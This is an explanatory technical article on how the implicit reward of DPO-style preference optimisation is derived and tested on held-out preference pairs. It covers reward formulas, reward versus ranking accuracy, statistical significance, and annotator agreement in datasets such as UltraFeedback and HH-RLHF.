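# Testing how implicit rewards in preference optimisation generalise, using held-out preference data

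## Preference data and the reward hidden in a trained model

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response, and training moves the model's probabilities towards that response and away from the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually called DPO. Its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to a by-product of training, a score that the finished model defines for any response. This score is called the implicit reward and is computed from probabilities alone. The mathematics behind DPO explains why the score exists but does not guarantee that it will rank responses correctly on comparisons the model has never seen, so researchers hold some comparisons back from training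 and count how often the better response gets the higher score.

### Preference pairs and who labels them

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for a widely used open-source training tool, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Most real pairs have no such clearly correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better.

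The goldfish case is closer to the reason people collect preference pairs. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a response, so comparisons serve as a proxy. Comparisons also tend to be easier to collect than written examples, since a person can often say which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one.

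Traditionally, a model that has already learned to imitate good example responses (supervised fine-tuning) produces two answers to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two machine-written responses and a human's choice between them. The annotator can also be a model, so what counts as "better" depends on the person or model doing the labelling. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had GPT-4 label some of their pairs. In part of their work on *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model called PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

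### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, its neural network produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden representation, and a final matrix turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its context:

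$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, called the policy, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. In practice people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.693 − 0.916 − 0.105, or about −1.71.

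The policy can score a response without generating it. An evaluator feeds in the finished text and reads off the probability of each token, so the same procedure works on text that a person or another model wrote. Running a stored set of comparisons through a trained policy depends on this.

### The Bradley-Terry model and explicit reward models

To learn from choices, a method needs some assumption about how choices arise. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical quality $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

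$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose "blue" has a reward of 2 and "green" a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that annotators pick "blue" about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Equal rewards give an even split, and a difference of 3 gives about 95% for the response with the higher reward.

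People do not always behave as this convenient idealisation requires. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list two ways it fails. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison, and no assignment of a single number to each option can reproduce that cycle. Annotators also differ, and a set of pairwise choices cannot show which types of annotator made them.

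The direct way to use the assumption is to train a model that outputs the reward. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added linear layer, which reads the hidden representation of the prompt and response together and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Its training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

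where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the training pairs. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 1 contributes a loss of 0.31, and one in which it trails by 1 contributes 1.31. The loss never looks at a reward on its own, only at the gap within a pair.

### From a reward to a policy, and back

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains an explicit reward model first and then trains the policy to produce responses that score well on it. The second stage has a brake:

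$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually a copy of the policy before this training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and because without it a policy can collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

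DPO starts from the observation that this problem has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the same course, takes the algebra one line at a time. Writing the KL term out as an average turns the quantity to maximise into the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ makes it a minimisation, and since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

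$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up according to its reward. If those scaled numbers summed to one, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. They do not sum to one, so the derivation divides them by their total, the partition function $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This leaves an extra term, $-\log Z(x)$, but the policy has no influence on that term and the minimisation can ignore it. The best policy is therefore the rescaled reference model itself:

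$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

We can apply the formula to a simplified sky example in which "blue" and "green" are the only possible responses. Their rewards are 2 and 1, as before, and a badly informed reference model gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the scaled values are $0.2\,e^{2}\approx1.48$ and $0.8\,e\approx2.17$. Their sum $Z$ is about 3.65, so the best policy gives "blue" probability 0.405 and "green" 0.595. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty is weaker and the probability of "blue" rises to 0.65.

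For real text the formula is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response anyone could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and drops out:

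$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm, averaged over the training pairs, gives the DPO loss. It is the explicit reward model's loss with one substitution. Where the added layer's output stood, there is now

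$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and this is the implicit reward. No second network and no reinforcement learning enter into it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress how close the two kinds of reward model are: the same data, the same loss and the same underlying language model can produce either, and only the computation of the reward differs.

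In the sky example with $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are $\log(0.405/0.2)\approx0.70$ for "blue" and $\log(0.595/0.8)\approx-0.30$ for "green". Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z\approx1.30$, so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards. The policy still assigns "green" the higher probability, because the implicit reward measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model, not how probable the response now is. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero.

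The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Its gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss can still fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls by more.

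Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the log-ratio form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and under mild assumptions each such family of rewards has a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Implicit rewards can therefore be compared between two responses to the same prompt, but not across prompts. The theorem establishes which rewards a policy can represent, not which one a finite network will learn from some tens of thousands of pairs. One likely problem, which Raheja and Pochhi note, is that the log-ratio is poorly calibrated for responses to which the reference model gives very little probability. The original DPO paper left open how well a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar data, compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

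### Why anyone tests the reward on unseen pairs

The most common reason to test implicit rewards on held-out pairs, which are kept out of training, is to check whether training is working. A policy can learn to rank its training pairs by memorising details of those responses, so only held-out pairs can show whether it has learned something more general. Hugging Face's tool records the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses during training and evaluation, along with the average gap between them and the share of pairs ranked correctly. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, written for users of its training service, lists that share among the key metrics to watch.

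How well the implicit reward generalises matters more when it is used to produce training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample several responses to each prompt from a DPO-trained policy and rank them by the policy's own implicit reward. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses become the chosen and rejected responses in a new pair. They then run another round of DPO on these pairs, with the latest policy as the reference model, and repeat the cycle without any outside feedback. Mistakes in the ranking therefore enter the next round's training data. Chen and colleagues accept that the implicit reward is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, so they subtract a length penalty and mix in some of the original, externally labelled pairs. Lin and colleagues add that the responses change as the policy does, and the prompts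 may also be new, so the reward has to work on data unlike its training data.

Other work uses the implicit reward to select from existing data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects preference pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards of their two responses. The paper argues that the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training, whereas a separate reward model performs worse when the distribution of text shifts. The implicit reward does change with the policy, since it is computed from it, but testing whether it is accurate on new responses requires labelled pairs.

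Researchers also use the test to argue for one reward design over another. Some objectives developed after DPO keep its log-ratio reward, while SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-likelihood per token. Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, compared the two rewards on held-out pairs and took the result as a sign that "our reward design facilitates better generalization". This requires a stronger inference than checking on a training run does, because it treats one trained policy's score as evidence about the reward formula.

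For any of these purposes, the source of the held-out pairs matters. In-distribution tests use pairs from the same source as the training pairs, typically a slice of the same dataset set aside beforehand. Out-of-distribution tests use pairs from a different source. These may contain new kinds of prompt, such as code after training on chat, or familiar prompts with responses that are paraphrased, translated or written by another model.

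## How reward accuracy is computed

Wherever the held-out pairs come from, the test yields a single number, the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues define it for a reward function $r$ and a set $S$ of preference pairs as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in S}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_w)=r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

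The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. A pair therefore scores 1 if its responses are ranked in the right order, 0.5 if they are tied, and 0 if they are ranked in the wrong order. A reward function that gives every response the same number ties every pair, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

### From log-probabilities to a percentage

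One pass of the prompt and the chosen response through the policy gives $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, a sum over the response tokens only, and a second pass gives the same quantity for the rejected response. The log-ratio reward also needs both sums from the reference model, which makes four passes per pair. The reference model never changes, so an evaluator can compute its sums once and store them. Computing reward accuracy takes much less compute than measuring a win rate because it doesn't require generating text or having a judge read it.

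Hugging Face's training library, TRL, logs the result as "rewards/accuracies". Its documentation defines this as the proportion of examples in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so a tie counts as incorrect. Meng and colleagues use the same strict inequality. How ties are counted hardly matters for a trained policy, because two sums over dozens of tokens are almost never exactly equal. But before the first training step, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair ties. Rounding errors aside, accuracy is then 0% under TRL's definition and 50% if ties get half credit. A training curve that climbs from 0% may therefore have started with a policy that had learned nothing, rather than one that ranked every pair backwards.

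TRL's documentation defines the reward behind this metric only as the log-ratio, although the library offers more than a dozen losses, including one with SimPO's length normalisation. When comparing runs with different losses, it helps to check which formula produced the logged figure. PyTorch's code for the RSO loss also computes the loss and rewards separately. It takes four log-probabilities per pair and returns a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the gap between the responses is large enough. It also returns two rewards, the same scaled log-ratios that DPO uses. The code detaches these rewards from the gradient calculation, so they have no effect on training.

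### Nine objectives, three reward formulas

The quantity that an objective's loss compares between the two responses determines the reward it implies. Meng and colleagues list SimPO with eight other objectives, and the table below groups all nine by this quantity. In the table, $s=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the summed log-likelihood of a response, $n$ is its number of tokens, $a=s/n$ is the average log-likelihood per token, and $d=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the log-ratio. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses, and the Greek letters other than $\sigma$ are constants that the user sets.

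| Objective | Loss on one pair | Reward formula |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta d_w-\beta d_l)$ | log-ratio |
| IPO | $\left(d_w-d_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | log-ratio |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(d_w-z_0))\big]+\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-d_l))\big]$ | log-ratio |
| R-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta d_w-\beta d_l+\alpha n_w-\alpha n_l)$ | log-ratio, with a length term |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)-\lambda s_w$ | summed log-likelihood |
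| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta-s_w+s_l)-\lambda s_w$ | summed log-likelihood |
| RRHF | $\max(0,\ a_l-a_w)-\lambda s_w$ | average log-likelihood |
| ORPO | $-a_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{e^{a_w}}{1-e^{a_w}}-\log\frac{e^{a_l}}{1-e^{a_l}}\right)$ | average log-likelihood |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\gamma)$ | average log-likelihood |

The last term in the CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF losses and the first term in the ORPO loss raise the likelihood of the chosen response, as supervised fine-tuning does. These terms affect what the policy learns, but they don't compare the chosen response with the rejected one, so the reward formula comes from the rest of the loss.

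KTO does not need pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the shape of their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each training example is a single response with a label of good or bad, and the table adds up the losses for one of each. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between policy and reference model, which the training code estimates from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch. It does not depend on which of two responses an evaluator is scoring, so it cancels in a comparison and leaves the log-ratio. (Meng and colleagues print the KTO loss with a plus sign where the original implies a minus. With the plus, training would raise the reward of bad responses.)

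The name of an objective does not always determine its reward formula. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a version of KTO without a reference model, which treats the reference as giving every response the same probability. The log-ratio then differs from the summed log-likelihood only by a constant, so this version's reward ranks the two responses in a pair as CPO's reward would.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) compares the odds of the responses. It converts each response's average log-likelihood $a$ into $p=e^{a}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and computes the odds as $p/(1-p)$. Because $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the odds rise with $p$, which rises with $a$, so the response with the higher average log-likelihood always has the higher odds. *RainbowPO* (2024), which brings many of these losses into one framework, likewise describes ORPO as length-normalised and free of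 a reference model.

For R-DPO, reward accuracy can depend on whether the evaluator includes the length term from the training loss. This term adds $\alpha$ times the length of each response to the scaled log-ratio, so that length can account for part of the annotators' choices and training puts less pressure on the policy to favour length. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one 3, but the chosen one is 50 tokens longer. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the chosen response scores 0.1 lower than the rejected one without the length term and 0.4 higher with it. A reported accuracy for R-DPO is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used.

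Grouping methods by reward formula is coarser than grouping them by loss. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, reduces an objective to a score, a weight and a link function (the curve applied to the gap in scores), and counts two objectives as equivalent only when all three match. His algorithm separates IPO from DPO because IPO uses a squared loss, and classifies KTO as having no such reduced form because the weight on a pair depends on the particular responses. IPO and KTO still rank held-out pairs by log-ratio, as DPO does. More surprisingly, the algorithm puts ORPO and SimPO in the same class. They do rank pairs the same way, but their losses are not interchangeable. A gap of 0.2 in average log-likelihood, which SimPO uses, becomes a gap in log-odds, which ORPO uses, of 0.28 when the averages are −1.2 and −1.4, and 0.80 when they are −0.2 and −0.4. ORPO's loss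 also has an extra likelihood term.

### Two pairs, scored three ways

The formulas can give different results for the same policy. In these two invented pairs, the first three rows are the raw measurements and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Pair A, chosen | Pair A, rejected | Pair B, chosen | Pair B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Summed log-likelihood, policy | −120 | −70 | −90 | −72 |
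| Summed log-likelihood, reference | −125 | −72 | −96 | −73 |
| Log-ratio | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Average log-likelihood, policy | −1.20 | −1.40 | −1.50 | −1.20 |

The log-ratio ranks both pairs correctly, the average log-likelihood ranks only Pair A correctly, and the summed log-likelihood ranks neither correctly. The same policy therefore has a reward accuracy of 100%, 50% or 0% on these two pairs, depending on the formula. ORPO's odds for Pair A are 0.43 for the chosen response and 0.33 for the rejected one, the same order as the average log-likelihoods.

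Length explains the disagreement on Pair A. Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so a response twice as long tends to have a lower total even when each of its tokens is more probable. Meng and colleagues give this length bias as their reason for rejecting the summed log-likelihood as a reward. Averaging removes the bias by dividing by length, while the log-ratio subtracts the reference model's sum over the same tokens. In Pair B the responses are equally long, so the sum and the average must agree, and the log-ratio differs because of the reference model, which gave the chosen response a log-likelihood 23 below that of the rejected one. Training narrowed the gap to 18, so the pair counts as a success under the log-ratio but still as a failure under the other two formulas.

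An evaluator can score a policy with a different reward formula from the one in its training loss. For example, an evaluator can compute a SimPO policy's log-ratio to its starting model, or a DPO policy's average log-likelihood. If a comparison scores each policy only with its own formula, both the training loss and the reward formula differ between the policies.

### Why beta and the target margin drop out

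In the DPO reward, $\beta$ multiplies both log-ratios. Any positive $\beta$ leaves the sign of the difference alone, so Pair A counts as right whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 10. The same holds for the $\beta$ in SimPO. (It fails for R-DPO when the evaluator includes the length term, because there the balance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can decide the order.)

SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ is part of the loss but not the reward, so the test counts a pair as correct whenever the chosen response has the higher reward, even if it leads by less than $\gamma$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, both within the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, the chosen and rejected responses in Pair A have rewards of −2.4 and −2.8. The chosen response leads by 0.4, so the pair counts as correct. The loss subtracts $\gamma$ from this lead, giving $-\log\sigma(-0.1)\approx0.74$, which is worse than the 0.69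 for an exact tie with no target margin. The test also leaves out the constants $\delta$ in SLiC-HF and $1/2\tau$ in IPO. All three constants still affect which policy training produces, so policies trained with different values of $\gamma$ can differ in accuracy.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

A second measure, ranking accuracy, resembles reward accuracy but uses no reference model and can give very different results. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define it as the share of pairs for which $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. They count ties as correct, but ties between likelihoods are rare enough that this makes little difference. They also report a version that divides each log-likelihood by the response's length.

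For the objectives without a reference model, the two measures coincide apart from ties. The reward accuracy of a CPO policy is its ranking accuracy, and that of a SimPO policy is its length-normalised ranking accuracy. They separate only when the reward is a log-ratio. Rearranging the condition for a correct pair makes the difference visible:

$$d_w>d_l\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}>\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

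Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference model did, while ranking accuracy counts it as correct if the policy gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Pair B is correct on reward accuracy but not on ranking accuracy. Such disagreements are common in practice. Meng and colleagues found that almost half the training pairs with the right DPO reward order had the wrong order by average log-likelihood.

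A low DPO loss does not rule this out. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward margin in Pair B is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, well below the 0.69 at the start of training. To make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, training would have to overcome the initial deficit of 23, which takes a reward margin above 2.3 and a loss below about 0.10. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on it is at most 0.6, the policy ranks it correctly too. A loss that low implies a positive reward margin, so the policy favours the chosen response by more than the reference model did.

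They consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because a deployed model samples from $\pi_\theta$ and not from its ratio to the reference, but they do not recommend it as a measure of model quality. Their argument also does not settle how to handle length. Meng and colleagues defend the average log-likelihood as an approximation to what guides generation, and some search procedures do rank candidate outputs by it. But ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, so it produces each response with its unnormalised probability, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to sample from the length-normalised version.

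### Where each score starts

Before preference training, the DPO log-ratio ties on every pair, but the average log-likelihood can already rank them. In the example, the reference model's averages for the chosen and rejected responses are −1.25 and −1.44 in Pair A, which it ranks correctly, and −1.60 and −1.22 in Pair B, which it ranks incorrectly. Training changes all four averages but not the rankings, so accuracy stays at 50%. Accuracy under the log-ratio rises from 50%, with two ties, to 100%, with both pairs ranked correctly.

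The starting accuracy of the average log-likelihood depends on the model and the data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found it to be low for most reference models on most public preference datasets, even though many of these models had probably trained on the chosen responses. Training a model to imitate good responses does not teach it what is wrong with bad ones. When Hong and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data, the log-likelihood of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones.

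A DPO policy and a SimPO policy that both reach 70% accuracy can therefore have learned different amounts. If the SimPO policy started at 58% and the DPO policy at 50%, they gained 12 and 20 points respectively. These gains are not fully comparable, because the DPO policy's initial 50% comes from ties, which give no information about any pair, while the SimPO policy's 58% may include many correct rankings and many wrong ones that training then has to reverse. Evaluating the starting model with the same formula takes one extra run and makes the final accuracy much easier to interpret.

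### How much of a difference is chance

A held-out set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a reward ranks a proportion $p$ of all such pairs correctly and the test uses $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2000}}\approx0.0097$$

for an accuracy of 75% on 2,000 pairs. That is about 1 percentage point, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 73% to 77%. With 500 pairs the error doubles.

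Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different calculation, based on the pairs that only one of them ranks correctly. Suppose that, out of 2,000 pairs, both models rank 1,360 correctly and both get 360 wrong. The first model alone is right on another 160, and the second alone on another 120, so their accuracies are 76% and 74%. If the models were equally good, the 280 pairs on which they disagree would split about evenly. The standard error of the difference is close to $\sqrt{160+120}/2000$, or 0.84 points, and the 2-point gap is 2.4 times as large. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, which makes the same gap look unremarkable. The paired calculation is called McNemar's test, and it can't be done from papers that publish only the two percentages, because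 it requires both models' results on every pair.

Both calculations assume that pairs are independent. A dataset with several pairs per prompt contains less information than its size suggests, because a model's errors on pairs that share a prompt may be correlated. The calculations also leave out variation between training runs. A different random seed produces a different policy, so Razin and colleagues trained each of their reward models with three seeds. The standard deviations across seeds reached 1.2 points even after averaging over six language models, as much as the sampling error on 2,000 pairs. When counting which type of reward model won a comparison, they treated accuracies within 1 point of each other as a tie. None of this accounts for errors in the labels, which a larger test set does not reduce.

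### Margins, log loss and calibration

Accuracy uses only the sign of the gap between two rewards, while the reward margin also includes its size, so accuracy and the average margin can move in opposite directions. Four pairs with margins of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 have an accuracy of 75% and an average margin of 0.125. If the margins were 5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the accuracy would drop to 25% and the average would rise to 1.175. Margins also depend on scale, because doubling $\beta$ in the reward formula doubles every margin without changing any ranking. Razin and colleagues therefore divide margins by the standard deviation of the rewards before comparing models. They use the absolute margin, which measures how far apart the two rewards are, regardless of whether the right response has the higher one. The size of this gap matters if the reward will be used in reinforcement learning, because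 earlier work by Razin and others proved that rewards with little spread make such training slow.

Log loss, the Bradley-Terry training loss averaged over held-out pairs, penalises confident mistakes. A reward that ties on every pair has a log loss of 0.69. With DPO's reward and $\beta=0.1$, Pair A contributes 0.55 and Pair B 0.47. A pair ranked wrongly by a margin of 5 would contribute about 5.0, as much as nine or ten pairs like these, but would lower accuracy no more than any other error. Held-out log loss can therefore worsen during training while accuracy stays flat, if the margins grow on pairs the reward still ranks wrongly.

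Calibration compares the confidence implied by the reward margins with the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 2.2 means that annotators should pick the higher-scoring response 90% of the time. Suppose an evaluator collects 400 held-out pairs whose rewards differ by about 2.2 and finds that annotators chose the higher-scoring response in only 300. The reward is overconfident, since 75% corresponds to a margin of 1.1. Halving every reward would correct the probabilities for this group without changing the accuracy.

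## What the held-out labels measure

Reward accuracy, log loss and calibration all treat the label on a held-out pair as the right answer. In the public datasets, that label usually records a single choice by a crowdworker, chatbot user or language model, and a second annotator would often have chosen differently. A reward can therefore be marked wrong for ranking a pair correctly, and can score better by reproducing annotator habits that have little to do with quality.

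### Four datasets and their annotators

Tests of implicit rewards draw heavily on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | 17 language models, four responses per prompt | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 training pairs, 8,552 test pairs | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers |
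| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 33,000 conversations | Two chatbots per conversation | The chatbots' users |
| Summarisation (TL;DR) | 64,832 pairs | OpenAI models and the authors of Reddit posts | Trained, paid labellers |

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew the four responses to each prompt at random from a pool of models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored all four side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the scores gives up to six pairs per prompt. Other researchers, including Meng and colleagues, have built new pairs from the same prompts, so two papers that report accuracy on UltraFeedback may have used different responses and annotators.

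The HH-RLHF labels come from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at every turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the worse one. The workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The two goals conflict enough that explicit reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, so a single accuracy for HH-RLHF averages over two different tests.

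The summarisation labellers had much closer supervision. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave them paid training, detailed instructions and regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest performers. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the person who asks the question also judges the answers. Lin and colleagues describe the Chatbot Arena release as cleaned conversations from April to June 2023, and count 22,000 pairs in the version they used.

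The datasets also differ in how they handle close calls. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest preference rating. Stiennon and colleagues kept low-confidence labels for training but removed them from the validation set they used to choose between reward models. Removing close calls makes a test easier, so 75% accuracy on one dataset may be worse than 70% on another.

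### How often annotators agree

Even after training, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on only 72% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On one subset of the data, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports similar agreement on a much broader range of tasks, with 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 test pairs.

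Some of this disagreement is noise that more effort would remove. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Researchers who discussed a comparison reached about 95% agreement.

GPT-4 seems to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, so random answers would agree a third of the time. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with each student on 59% to 61%. It agreed with the students' majority vote on 69%. However, only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 was also less reliable on reasoning tasks such as coding and mathematics, where an expert who checked the answers agreed more with the students than with GPT-4.

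A second, indirect check on the GPT-4 labels comes from an explicit reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone. It predicted human labels on four other datasets with 65% to 68% accuracy. GPT-4's preferences are therefore quite informative about human ones, but a policy that scores 80% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs has matched GPT-4 on 80% of them, and it could agree with people considerably less often.

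### What random label errors do to the score

Suppose each pair has a correct order, a reward gets a share $a$ of the pairs right, and each label is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of the pair and of what the reward does with it. The reward matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

With $a=0.85$ and $e=0.2$, the observed accuracy is $0.68+0.03=71\%$. A perfect reward would score 80%, and one that guessed at random would score 50%. The factor $1-2e=0.6$ shrinks every difference between rewards, so a true lead of 5 points appears as a lead of 3. Since the sampling error stays about the same size, detecting that lead takes nearly three times as many pairs as it would with clean labels.

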